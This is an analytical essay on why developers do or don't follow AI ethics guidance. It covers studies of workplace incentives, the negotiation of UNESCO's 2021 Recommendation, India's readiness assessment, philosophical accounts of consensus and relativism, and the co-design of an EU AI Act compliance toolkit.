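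Agents would be much easier to experiment on than people. Researchers could give an agent the same task 400 times with an instruction and 400 times without it, which is roughly the sample size the 2018 experiment needed to detect a 10-point effect. They would have to repeat this with several agents and tasks, because whether one agent follows an instruction is weak evidence of whether another will.

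Some results would also be easier to judge than others. A program can record whether the agent asked for permission before publishing its code. But if the agent was told to make the bank's loan system fair, the researchers would have to choose a definition of fairness before they could say whether the agent had complied.

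## How employers and incentives affect the use of ethics guidance

In practice, a developer may fully agree with a guideline and still not follow it. Suppose a data scientist at a bank wants to compare a loan system's error rates across groups. The test takes two weeks, but the system launches on Friday. Only the head of lending can move the launch, and the data scientist's bonus depends on meeting the date.

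Many researchers think guidance usually fails mainly because employers don't give people the time, authority or reason to follow it. If they are right, differences in how data scientists and guideline writers rank fairness hardly matter. Plenty of evidence shows that such obstacles exist, but most of it comes from asking employees what gets in their way, which is a poor method for measuring how much each obstacle matters.

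### A review of 161 studies of industry

The review by Deng and colleagues is the largest collection of this evidence. It covers peer-reviewed papers published up to August 2025 that report interviews, surveys or other studies of people working on AI in industry. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched computer science databases by keyword, looked through the first 300 results of each search in more specialised databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of the nine reviewers annotated the papers, and the whole team helped to group the findings into themes. The reviewers excluded research on software in general, so the experiments on the ACM code would not qualify.

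More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 describe guidance and tools as too abstract, or as poorly suited to particular products and stages of work. More than 120 report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise or training, even when responsible AI is their job.

The review also describes how low priority affects responsible AI teams, which are short of staff and often have to fit their tests into a product team's schedule and budget. As a result, they check for bias only superficially. Some practitioners said that colleagues avoided this work because other projects had more resources. People at startups knew that testing for bias was important, but were too busy keeping the company in business to do much of it.

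Some companies have made documentation part of their employees' performance targets, and practitioners there kept doing it even though it was laborious. This evidence is more useful than complaints about deadlines because it connects a specific incentive to what people did. However, companies that set such targets may also differ from others in other ways.

The review has some large gaps. Only two of the papers used controlled experiments, three used contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work), and nine included participants from Asia. Its figures for the United States also conflict. 
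In one place, 130 papers, about 80% of the total, have American participants, but elsewhere the share of studies that recruited in the US is given as 38.42%. The second figure may be a percentage of something else, but the review doesn't explain it. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies developing generative AI.

### Why counting papers doesn't measure a cause

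A paper can mention several causes, so "more than 120 of 161" doesn't mean that low priority causes about three-quarters of the problem. If at least 121 papers mention low priority and at least 121 mention a lack of expertise, at least 81 must mention both (121 + 121 − 161). We can't tell from the counts which of the two contributed more to the problem in those 81.

A common obstacle can have little effect. Suppose researchers visit 100 companies. Staff at all 100 complain about deadlines, and staff at ten say that a manager has forbidden fairness tests. If every company gave its staff two more weeks, perhaps five would start testing. If the ten managers lifted their bans, perhaps all ten companies would. Deadlines would then be ten times as common a complaint as bans but prevent testing at half as many companies. Somebody has to change the deadline or the ban to find this out, so it matters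 that the review found only two controlled experiments.

The counts also depend on whom researchers ask. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Practitioners in their survey described 12 abandoned projects and five that the practitioners thought their organisations should have abandoned.

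| Reason for abandoning the system | Public incidents (91) | Practitioners' cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Lack of resources | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |
| Technical problems during development | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |

(The paper's text gives slightly different numbers for some of the public incidents.)

Organisations seem to drop AI systems for ethical reasons in the database, but seldom in the survey. Both sources may be accurate about the cases they cover. Systems enter the database because they caused a controversy, usually after release, and outsiders can't see a company's budget. The practitioners surveyed mostly described projects the public never heard of. Five of them had wanted to stop a project that went ahead, and none gave an ethical reason.

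Interviews with employees have a similar bias, because few people will tell a researcher that they don't care about discrimination, and it is much easier to say that they had no time. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) concludes from practitioners' accounts that ethical failings come less from individual indifference than from working conditions. That may well be true, but indifferent practitioners would probably have given similar accounts. Some practitioners in the older studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed believed that their work raised no ethical issues, so they would have had no reason to complain about a lack of time to deal with them.

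### What predicts responsible practice among product managers

The study of product managers by Smith and colleagues lists obstacles and also compares people whose employers offer different kinds of support. All 25 interviewees worked in the United States, mostly for technology companies. The 303 survey respondents came from the online platform Prolific, and 53% of them lived in the US. Everyone used generative AI at work, but this could range from building it into a product to asking a chatbot to summarise a meeting. Only about half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and most of the others worked in related jobs such as marketing and design.

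The interviewees said employers reward speed. One explained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so a person who delays a product for further checks may hurt their chances of promotion. Another assumed that colleagues had already checked the tools for ethical problems, because so many teams had to approve a product before release.

In the survey, 37% of respondents said that a lack of incentives made it harder to use generative AI responsibly, and 46% said the same of a lack of resources or tools. The most common answer, chosen by 232 people (77%), was a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. Yet 83 people (27%) said they faced no challenges. Those two counts add up to 315, so at least 12 of the 303 respondents must have ticked both boxes. Either some people answered carelessly or there is a mistake in the table.

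Respondents also reported which of eight responsible practices they followed. The most common was protecting private data (47%), which a person can do without anyone's permission. Only 30% tested for bias, 25% audited their AI tools and 14% did adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

Smith and colleagues then used regression to estimate how each practice was related to four workplace conditions, controlling for company size and industry.

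| Condition at work | Odds ratios across the eight practices | Statistically significant for |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders committed to responsible AI | 1.94 to 4.42 | All eight |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 to 7.06 | All eight |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 to 14.44 | All eight |
| Clear incentives | 1.55 to 4.14 | Six |

According to the paper's summary, leadership and principles made some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". But the 14.44 figure is for policies and adversarial testing, and it is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For ethics training, the odds ratio for having principles was 7.06. Suppose 20% of people at companies without principles had taken the training. Their odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 7.06 gives odds of 1.77 for people at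 companies with principles, which is a probability of 1.77 / 2.77, or 64%. They would be about three times as likely to have taken the training, not seven times, though that is still a big difference.

Smith and colleagues conclude that people can protect data or document a system without incentives from their employer, but need those incentives for demanding work such as audits. This is plausible because audits require staff and money, but the evidence for a sharp division is weak. The two practices with no significant link to incentives had odds ratios of 1.55, while the practice with the next lowest ratio, 1.87, did have a significant link. With 303 people, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

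The study also can't separate the effect of the employer from the effect of the person, because the questionnaire didn't measure respondents' personal values. A person who cares about fairness is more likely to take the training, and may learn there that the company has principles. A colleague who doesn't care may never have heard of either. The survey would record these two as working under different conditions, although they have the same employer. People who care about ethics may also look for jobs at companies that take it seriously. Google funded the research, and respondents reported on their own behaviour.

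### Whether employers enforce their codes

Research on other kinds of work suggests that an ethics document's effect depends on what the employer does with it. *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of unethical behaviour at work for the UK's professional body for human resources. It cites an analysis of 136 studies which found that having a code of ethics does very little by itself, while enforcing one has a moderate effect. This fits the experiments in which showing people the ACM code, which nobody was going to enforce, made no detectable difference.

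This seems to conflict with the survey in which product managers whose employers had principles and policies reported more of every practice. One possible explanation is that companies with written policies also tend to enforce them. Smith and colleagues suggest that employers may introduce principles and training as part of one strategy, which would make the principles look more effective than they are.

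The same review gives some support to explanations based on personal character and values. People with a strong general concern for others behaved less unethically, and people who readily manipulate others behaved worse. These effects were also moderate, while monitoring employees had a large effect. This difference does not establish that employers have more influence than character, because Barends and colleagues set out to include only studies that found a medium or large effect. Weak influences, whether personal or organisational, would tend to be missing.

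Much of this research also concerns theft, fraud and lying, where people generally know they are doing something wrong. A data scientist who uses postcodes without thinking about race doesn't know there is anything to report. Threatening to punish unfairness won't help this person recognise it.

### How values and incentives affect each other

Values and incentives can overlap as explanations for how staff use ethics guidance, because managers' values can shape the incentives they set. If a bank's head of lending cares more about growth than fairness, the bank may reward product launches and leave fairness tests unfunded. The data scientist experiences this as an organisational obstacle, but it comes from a difference in values between the head of lending and whoever wrote the guideline. The usual surveys of developers would miss this difference because they don't include the managers who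 set the incentives.

Competition also constrains managers. A bank's head of lending may care about fairness but fear that a competitor will launch first. Barends and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to act unethically on behalf of their organisation when it faced strong competition. If every bank faces this pressure, replacing one manager with a more principled one may not change much.

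Employees can also come to share their employer's priorities. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes how deadlines and performance targets narrow practitioners' moral reasoning, and interprets this as an adaptation to workplaces that treat productivity as success. Suppose the data scientist writes three reports on unequal error rates and the head of lending ignores them all. The data scientist stops writing reports, and after a few years stops looking for the problem. A researcher who then surveys the data scientist will find that fairness is a low priority for them, and may conclude that this explains the missing tests, though it would be more accurate to say that the job shaped the data scientist's values.

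People who don't adapt may leave, which would have the same effect on the average. An apparent national difference can also arise this way. Several studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that technically trained practitioners in Asia played down responsible AI and often cited employers who put innovation before ethics.

Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the anti-trafficking workers Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed shared a purpose and still made different ethical decisions. Police analysts and support workers also face organisational pressures, but these have little to do with profit.

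### Law as a reason to comply

A law can make people act on a value they don't hold. If a bank will lose its licence unless it tests for discrimination, the head of lending has a reason to pay for the test even if they care only about growth. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often mention legal risk when asking for money and staff, because it turns an optional ethical exercise into a condition of doing business. Even the prospect of a law can be enough, as some companies create policies and specialist jobs before anyone enforces the rules.

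The same review warns about symbolic compliance, where an organisation adopts the procedures a law seems to call for without changing what it does. It cites Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by setting up formal procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith, even if treatment of workers stayed the same. Something similar may be happening with AI. In studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where anti-discrimination laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it.

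If the law only tells a bank to "assess fairness", the bank can comply by filing a form that nobody reads. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on who makes decisions, for example by requiring organisations to justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The bank would find it harder to meet these requirements with a form alone, but its staff would still have to decide which kind of fairness to assess.

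Legal duties can also discourage the work they are meant to support. Chappidi and Singh cite evidence that record-keeping rules sometimes dissuade practitioners from building systems that record protected data. A bank could then have no ethnicity data for its fairness tests.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If incentives matter most, the same staff should behave differently when the rules change. If values matter most, people with different values should behave differently under the same rules. A good study would vary both incentives and values. The invented figures below show the share of data scientists who run a fairness test before launch.

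| Priority the person gives to fairness | Bonus for a punctual launch | Two extra weeks and no bonus | Law requires the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 95% |

In this example, values make a difference of 10 percentage points when the bank pays a launch bonus, 40 points when it gives people time, and none when the law requires the test. Researchers who studied only banks with launch bonuses would find that values hardly matter there, but they would be wrong to conclude that the same would be true if those banks gave people more time.

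An experiment from 2020 comes fairly close to this design. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same job, which was to predict the mathematics scores of 20,000 people from biographical details. Most of the engineers were attending a university course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

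- One group received training data that didn't represent the population properly, a common problem in practice.
- Another received data without this problem.
- A third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the flaw.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good predictions.

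Most of the bias in the predictions came from the flawed data. Engineers with better data also worked longer and responded more to the rewards, which accounted for about a third of the benefit of the better data. An employer who offers a bonus but supplies poor data may therefore get little for the money. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the written guidance did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and the group given the guidance produced worse algorithms than the group given only the reminder. The guidance may have failed just because it was hard to apply, not because of managers or a lack of concern.

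Cowgill and colleagues also compared different kinds of engineer under the same conditions and found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased code. Women had rated all seven values higher than men did in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, so a group's stated priorities may not show up in its work. However, the comparison doesn't test values directly, because the bias test measured how readily people associate men with careers, and someone can make that association quickly and still care a great deal about fairness. A direct test would have required asking the engineers how important fairness was to them before the task began.

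There is also little evidence on which incentives work best. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment that would offer AI developers rewards or threaten them with sanctions in imaginary situations, but it reports no results. The researchers predict that rewards will make developers more willing to document and explain their decisions without being told to, because rewards make people feel more capable and less controlled. One reward they suggest is a bounty for finding bias, like the payments companies already make to people who report security flaws.

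Researchers could use changes in the law to study people in real jobs. Suppose a bank has data scientists in two countries, and one country starts to require fairness tests. Researchers could measure everyone's values beforehand, then compare how much testing increases in each country. If testing rises by 50 percentage points where the law changed and by 10 where it didn't, the law probably accounts for about 40 of the 50 points. Researchers could also check whether people who cared about fairness from the start did more than the law required, such as investigating a gap instead of just recording it.

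Researchers could learn even more by following the same people after a requirement ends. If the data scientists stop fairness testing within a month, they were probably doing it because the law required it. If they continue, they may have come to value it, or it may have become a habit. Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by moving some of the data scientists to a project with no established routine and seeing whether they ask for a fairness test there.

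## Writing guidance for groups that disagree: UNESCO's Recommendation and an EU AI Act toolkit

Laws and bonuses can persuade a bank to run a fairness test, but someone still has to write down what the bank should test for. If readers disagree about fairness, writers can look for principles everyone accepts and leave the details to each country or company. They can also bring different kinds of people together to work out the details. UNESCO's member states mostly looked for common principles when negotiating the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. A group of academics and software developers worked out the details together when designing a toolkit for the EU's AI Act.

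### How 193 governments agreed on a text

In March 2020, UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all of the organisation's regions to draft the Recommendation. They revised their first version after a public consultation that summer. According to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 611 people from more than 54 countries took part in discussions led by two research groups in Montreal. UNESCO then asked its members for written comments and received them from 48 governments, about a quarter of the total.

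Experts nominated by governments negotiated the text online in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records who objected to what. About 300 participants represented 102 member states and 49 observers, including the United States, which was not a member at the time. Delegates covered so little of the draft in the first week that they spent more than 40 hours over another 12 days on over 300 proposed amendments before the second session.

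One dispute was about whether local custom should limit universal rights. Under the draft, governments should make sure that AI complies with human rights law and take local customs and religious traditions into account, but human rights are universal and come first. Iran and Russia wanted to delete the wording that gave human rights precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions. The other delegates regarded the text as a delicate compromise and kept both.

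Delegates compromised elsewhere too. Some governments wanted to recognise only the rights in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so delegates stopped describing access to information as a right but continued to describe privacy as one. Russia objected unsuccessfully to the term "gender diversity", but persuaded the others to add that governments would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". This was a small concession, since the text was not binding anyway. Several times, delegates refused to weaken a provision because it would not be binding.

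UNESCO's 193 members adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (Global Issues, 2021) quotes Audrey Azoulay, then director-general, recalling that many people had thought agreement would be "extremely hard if not impossible". The agreement was a diplomatic achievement, though a voluntary text commits governments to less than a treaty does.

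### What the text fixes and what it leaves open

The final version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Some of its provisions are fairly specific. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and no country should give AI systems legal personality. People should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, such as a rejected loan application, and take it to a staff member who can correct it.

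Other provisions leave the important choice to the reader. AI should improve people's "quality of life", but individuals and groups may define the term for themselves as long as they respect human rights. When principles conflict, governments and companies should assess the context, consult the people concerned and limit rights only where lawful, necessary and proportionate.

Suppose a bank wants to record applicants' ethnicity so that it can check for discrimination. UNESCO tells governments to protect data about race as especially sensitive and to encourage datasets that people can break down "on gender and other bases". An analyst who wants to collect the data and a colleague who doesn't could both quote the Recommendation in support of their position. The bank might satisfy both provisions by storing the data securely, but the Recommendation doesn't specify whether the bank should collect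 it.

Groups can agree on a list while disagreeing about what a word in it means. UNESCO's member states agreed that people have equal worth regardless of race, colour, descent and a dozen or so other characteristics. The United Nations committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination interprets "descent" in that treaty as including caste, and India's government has long rejected this interpretation, but both could accept the word in UNESCO's list.

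### India's readiness assessment

Countries differ in their laws, wealth and technical skills, so UNESCO promised to help governments find out how ready they were to apply the Recommendation. It launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* describes how assessors answer questions about a country's law, society, economy, science and education, and technology. They combine statistics with written judgements.

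The method produces a diagnosis of one country. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that it is not a fixed rubric for comparing policies. This makes the method easier to adapt to local conditions, but outsiders have a harder time telling whether a government is doing well.

UNESCO and India's information technology ministry launched the country's assessment in New Delhi in February 2026 (UNESCO, 2026). Their partners were the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, and the law firm Ikigai Law. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the work. The assessors consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

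They found a strong pool of talent and a growing number of projects in several languages. UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* summarises their priorities for improvement, which included stronger legal and ethical oversight and better coordination between the central and state governments. Outlook Business' *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness* reported their finding that smaller cities had yet to benefit fully from public investment in computing. According to TelecomLive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness*, the people consulted supported the government's preference for principles over detailed rules but wanted a clearer review of gaps in regulation.

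These are sensible priorities for a ministry, but they wouldn't help an Indian lender decide whether to accept lower credit scores from Dalits, which is where people's ideas of fairness differ most. The government also helped produce the assessment of its own policies. That may make it more willing to act on the advice, but it is a reason to look for outside evidence.

The largest outside study is *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Researchers in 135 countries and territories looked for AI policies and for signs that governments had carried them out, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Where a policy covered a topic, such as children's rights, they found evidence of implementation 55% of the time, and 45% in developing countries. Only 18% of the countries required public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

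The study also found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had used AI in ways that posed serious risks to human rights or democracy. These uses include social scoring and mass surveillance, which the Recommendation specifically rejects. So at least some governments seem to have endorsed a rule they don't follow. They may never have shared the value behind it, or they may share it but care more about security.

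Adams and colleagues drew on UNESCO's Recommendation for their index, but the index doesn't test it directly. The methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), matches UNESCO's policy areas to the index's measures, but has no measure for development and international cooperation. A government may also have adopted a policy because of the EU's AI Act or pressure at home, and the index can't separate these influences from UNESCO's.

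### How people can accept a rule for different reasons

People can support the same rule without sharing the same reasons, or even the same morality. So it may still be possible to write one set of principles for everyone, even though the experts from ten countries understood privacy and fairness in different ways.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society can be stable when its members hold incompatible religious and philosophical views. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own view. For example, a believer may support religious freedom because they think forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they think the state should not promote religion. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough to win. People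 in an overlapping consensus would still support religious freedom if they gained power.

The philosopher Charles Taylor applied the idea to human rights in the essay *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*. Westerners often justify these rights by the dignity of the individual, but Taylor described Thai Buddhists who arrived at similar norms from a commitment to non-violence. UNESCO had already encountered this kind of agreement when it consulted philosophers about human rights in the 1940s. One of them, Jacques Maritain, told of people with violently opposed ideologies who said they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

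Something similar happened in 2021, when the British delegation asked where a paragraph about human interconnectedness had come from. UNESCO said the inspiration was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The paragraph doesn't mention Ubuntu, so a Christian or a socialist can accept it without adopting the philosophy.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on a particular decision without agreeing on a theory that would justify it. One delegate may oppose social scoring because it is degrading, and another because officials will make mistakes. Sunstein noted that people can also agree on an abstract principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. The Recommendation's rule against social scoring is closer to the first kind of agreement,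 and its call for fairness is closer to the second. Its narrower provisions may therefore be worth more than its broader ones, because a government that breaks a narrow provision can't so easily say that it understood it differently.

Universal principles can also protect people from their own communities. If guidance followed local custom, a lender could cite custom to justify refusing to lend to Dalits. A rule that gives the household the final say wouldn't help a woman who shares a phone with her husband and wants to apply for a loan without his knowledge. The people who explain a community's values to outsiders often benefit from those values. Everyone else can appeal to a rule that those people can't rewrite, and this is the best reason for UNESCO's text to put human rights above custom.

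### When two accepted values conflict

Agreement of this kind may last only until values conflict. Suppose two people support a rule that banks must protect applicants' privacy, one because they think individuals should control their own lives and the other because they think gossip about debts damages families. They agree that the bank must not sell its data. Then a husband asks the bank whether his wife has applied for a loan. The first person wants the bank to refuse. The second may think the husband is entitled to know, because the debt could damage his reputation too. Their answers depend on reasons they didn't need to discuss when they wrote the rule.

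Giving human rights precedence doesn't help when two human rights conflict. The bank that wants to record ethnicity, for example, has to weigh the right to privacy against the right to freedom from discrimination. Rawls ranked his principles of justice, putting basic liberties ahead of economic gains, but UNESCO's members did not rank their ten principles. Taylor expected this kind of problem and thought that people who had agreed on norms would then have to understand each other's reasons.

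Oguine and colleagues argue that frameworks like UNESCO's and the OECD's can produce superficial compliance that hides real differences in values. They propose giving local communities more authority and continuing to negotiate values over time. That would help when outsiders misunderstand local conditions, but it doesn't settle which local people should have the authority. The husband and wife in the example are both local. Governments also negotiated UNESCO's Recommendation, so a group that its own government ignores could have been ignored in those negotiations too.

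Defenders of universal guidance can fairly answer that no text could settle every conflict in advance. A global document can instead recommend a procedure, such as an explanation and a review by a person, and leave hard cases to regulators and courts. This is probably the best that 193 governments could do. But the bank's staff have to answer the husband today, and the case may never reach a court.

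### Why disagreement doesn't show what guidance should say

Surveys and interviews can establish that groups hold different moral views, a claim philosophers call descriptive relativism. Moral relativism is the further claim that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to some group's standards, so no group's standards are correct for everyone.

Descriptive relativism doesn't prove moral relativism, because when two groups disagree, one of them may be wrong. Many societies have accepted slavery, and few people now think this made it right. If a poll found that most of a bank's customers opposed lending to Dalits, the bank would learn what its customers think but not whether Dalits should get loans.

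Disagreement might still be evidence about morality. In *Ethics* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that moral codes vary because people tend to approve of the way they already live, not because some societies perceive moral facts better than others. He concluded that there are no objective moral values. Even if he is right, his argument casts as much doubt on local custom as on the principles of international organisations.

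Moral relativism also doesn't imply that guideline writers should leave other cultures alone. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that people who draw this conclusion rely on a rule of tolerance they treat as universal. A relativist would also have to say which group's standards count. The woman with the shared phone belongs to a family, a religion, a generation and a country, and these may disagree about her loan.

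Writers still have reasons to consider disagreement. It can reveal that readers will misunderstand a word, or reveal a harm the writers hadn't thought of, such as excluding people without smartphones. People also have some claim to a say in rules they will live under, even when they are mistaken.

A universal principle can require different rules in different places. The principle that everyone should have a real chance to apply for a loan, for example, might require paper forms where smartphones are rare and nothing extra where everybody has one.

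### Building a toolkit for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places extra duties on providers of high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. In *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*, Tomasz Hollanek and colleagues describe how academics in the UK and an Italian AI company built a free online tool to help developers comply. The company contacted the academics in late 2022, and both wanted the tool to go beyond the law and address inequalities of gender, race, disability and class.

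The two teams met online every week and held two design workshops in person. They also recruited an advisory board, with 12 members in the first round of feedback and 23 in the second. The board included lawyers, engineers, product managers, disability specialists and feminist scholars. In the second round, its members made 177 comments on a working prototype.

The teams had a wide range of expertise, but not necessarily of values. They chose to work together partly because they already agreed on their aims, and they used the first workshop to check that their values were compatible. The project is therefore better evidence of how academics and developers can overcome different working habits than of how people with opposing values can write guidance together. The teams also left the needs of ordinary citizens, such as rejected loan applicants, for later research.

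The teams wanted more than the Act requires. They read it as not obliging developers to consult the people a system affects or assess the system's environmental impact, and as partly voluntary or vague on disability and redress. They added tasks on all of these, along with questions about working conditions and, at the board's suggestion, the option of not using AI.

The toolkit separates legal requirements from optional material. This is transparent and useful to compliance officers, but it also shows a hurried team what it can skip. A bank could complete the legal tasks without ever speaking to a rejected applicant. Companies can also make their own version of the toolkit, without the sections they consider irrelevant. These features make companies more likely to use the toolkit, but make it less certain that they will use the parts about justice.

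### How the design changed

The teams first planned the toolkit as a series of stages, from the initial idea to release. The advisory board encouraged them to treat ethics as continuing work, so they replaced the stages with seven connected topics that users can revisit. For instance, the toolkit prompts someone documenting a bank's data to return to the section on harms and consider who is missing from the data.

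The academics did not want users to tick off ethics as finished, and the original plan had no way to mark a task as complete. The company's developers pointed out that projects have deadlines and budgets, and that people need some sense of progress. The teams compromised by showing progress with colour instead of tick marks or percentages.

Board members also asked for more consistent use of terms such as "transparency", so the teams adopted the Act's definition throughout. This makes users less likely to follow the same instruction in different ways. But a definition chosen for legal compliance may leave out what other people want from transparency, such as a reason to trust the system.

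### What the test users could judge

In August and September 2024, 74 people tried the toolkit in three sessions. Three were executives at a small AI company, 17 worked at a multinational telecommunications company, and 54 were practitioners taking a master's course on ethical AI. They reviewed the toolkit's content and navigation and discussed who in their organisations might use it.

The testers found the navigation intuitive and wanted the toolkit to work with their project management software. Several asked whether completing every task would make them fully compliant with the Act, so the teams added an introduction explaining what users could expect. This was useful to learn, because a company that wrongly thought it had complied might stop looking for problems.

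The sessions did not test whether the toolkit improves decisions. Hollanek and colleagues list testing on real projects as future work. Almost three-quarters of the testers were also studying ethical AI, so they were probably more patient with a long ethics toolkit than the average product manager would be.

Involving people in the design of a tool could improve its use in two ways. The designers learn how people work, which benefits every later user. The participants may also feel that the tool is partly theirs and be more willing to use it, but that feeling won't influence later users. A researcher who surveys only the participants could mistake their sense of ownership for evidence that the tool is better.

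### Other ways to involve practitioners and the public

In *Co-Designing Checklists* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on an AI fairness checklist. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn informal efforts into a regular process and support employees who were already raising concerns. They also said it would have to fit their existing work and have their organisations' backing. As with the EU toolkit, the study collected opinions about how a checklist might help and did not measure its effects.

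Companies have also begun to involve people outside the technical team. Deng and colleagues found studies in which practitioners worked with data labellers, end users and outside experts, though often with difficulty. Workshops, a common way to design together, averaged only 12 participants in the studies they reviewed. That is enough people to spot a confusing instruction but too few to represent a country's views on fairness.

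*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) is unusual because Huang, Siddarth and colleagues measured how public input affected a finished system. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The AI company Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules written by its own staff. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, and performed about as well as the other on language and mathematics tasks.

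This is some evidence that participation can do more than please the participants. But it compares only two sets of rules, so it doesn't show that public input generally reduces bias. The developers also applied the rules directly through training, whereas a bank's guideline has to be applied by employees, who may be short of time or disagree with it.

After the 2022 survey compared American practitioners with the public, its researchers suggested a less demanding form of public input. Guidelines could let practitioners set their own priorities but ask them to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. Since most respondents put privacy before fairness, a bank that wanted to collect ethnicity data for a fairness test would have to explain why, but could still collect the data if it had a good reason.

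The idea usefully makes people state a value judgement they might otherwise make without noticing. Its weakness is that it requires explanations only from those who depart from the majority. A bank that refused to collect the data, and so never discovered that it was rejecting too many Black applicants, would not have to justify its choice. It would be better to ask for reasons whichever value the bank puts first. The survey also can't provide a default where opinion is evenly divided, as public opinion was between fairness and performance.

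### Who decides when participants disagree

Inviting more people to take part usually produces more disagreement, and somebody then has to decide what to include. For the EU toolkit, the two teams sorted the board's comments into those they could act on, those they couldn't and those they would save for later. At UNESCO, the chairperson proposed rules about which amendments delegates could discuss, and most governments that lacked support gave way. In the chatbot experiment, the researchers left out statements that divided the participants, such as whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. Leaving out such statements makes it easier to find common ground, but it removes the questions on which people needed guidance.

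Voting is another option, which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with an American charity that distributes donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations receiving the food had different ideas about who should get each donation. The researchers helped participants build models of their preferences and used those models to cast votes. The participants still had to decide how much each group's vote should count, so even a voting system depends on an earlier judgement about who matters most.

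In a company, the person who controls the release usually makes the final decision. Consulting rejected loan applicants changes little if the bank's head of lending can ignore them without anyone finding out. Guidance could at least require the bank to name the person who decides and to record the objections. UNESCO recorded governments' objections, such as Singapore's concern that a provision on sharing code didn't specify who would receive it. A similar record wouldn't give the applicants a vote, but a regulator could use it to show that the bank had known about a problem before the launch.
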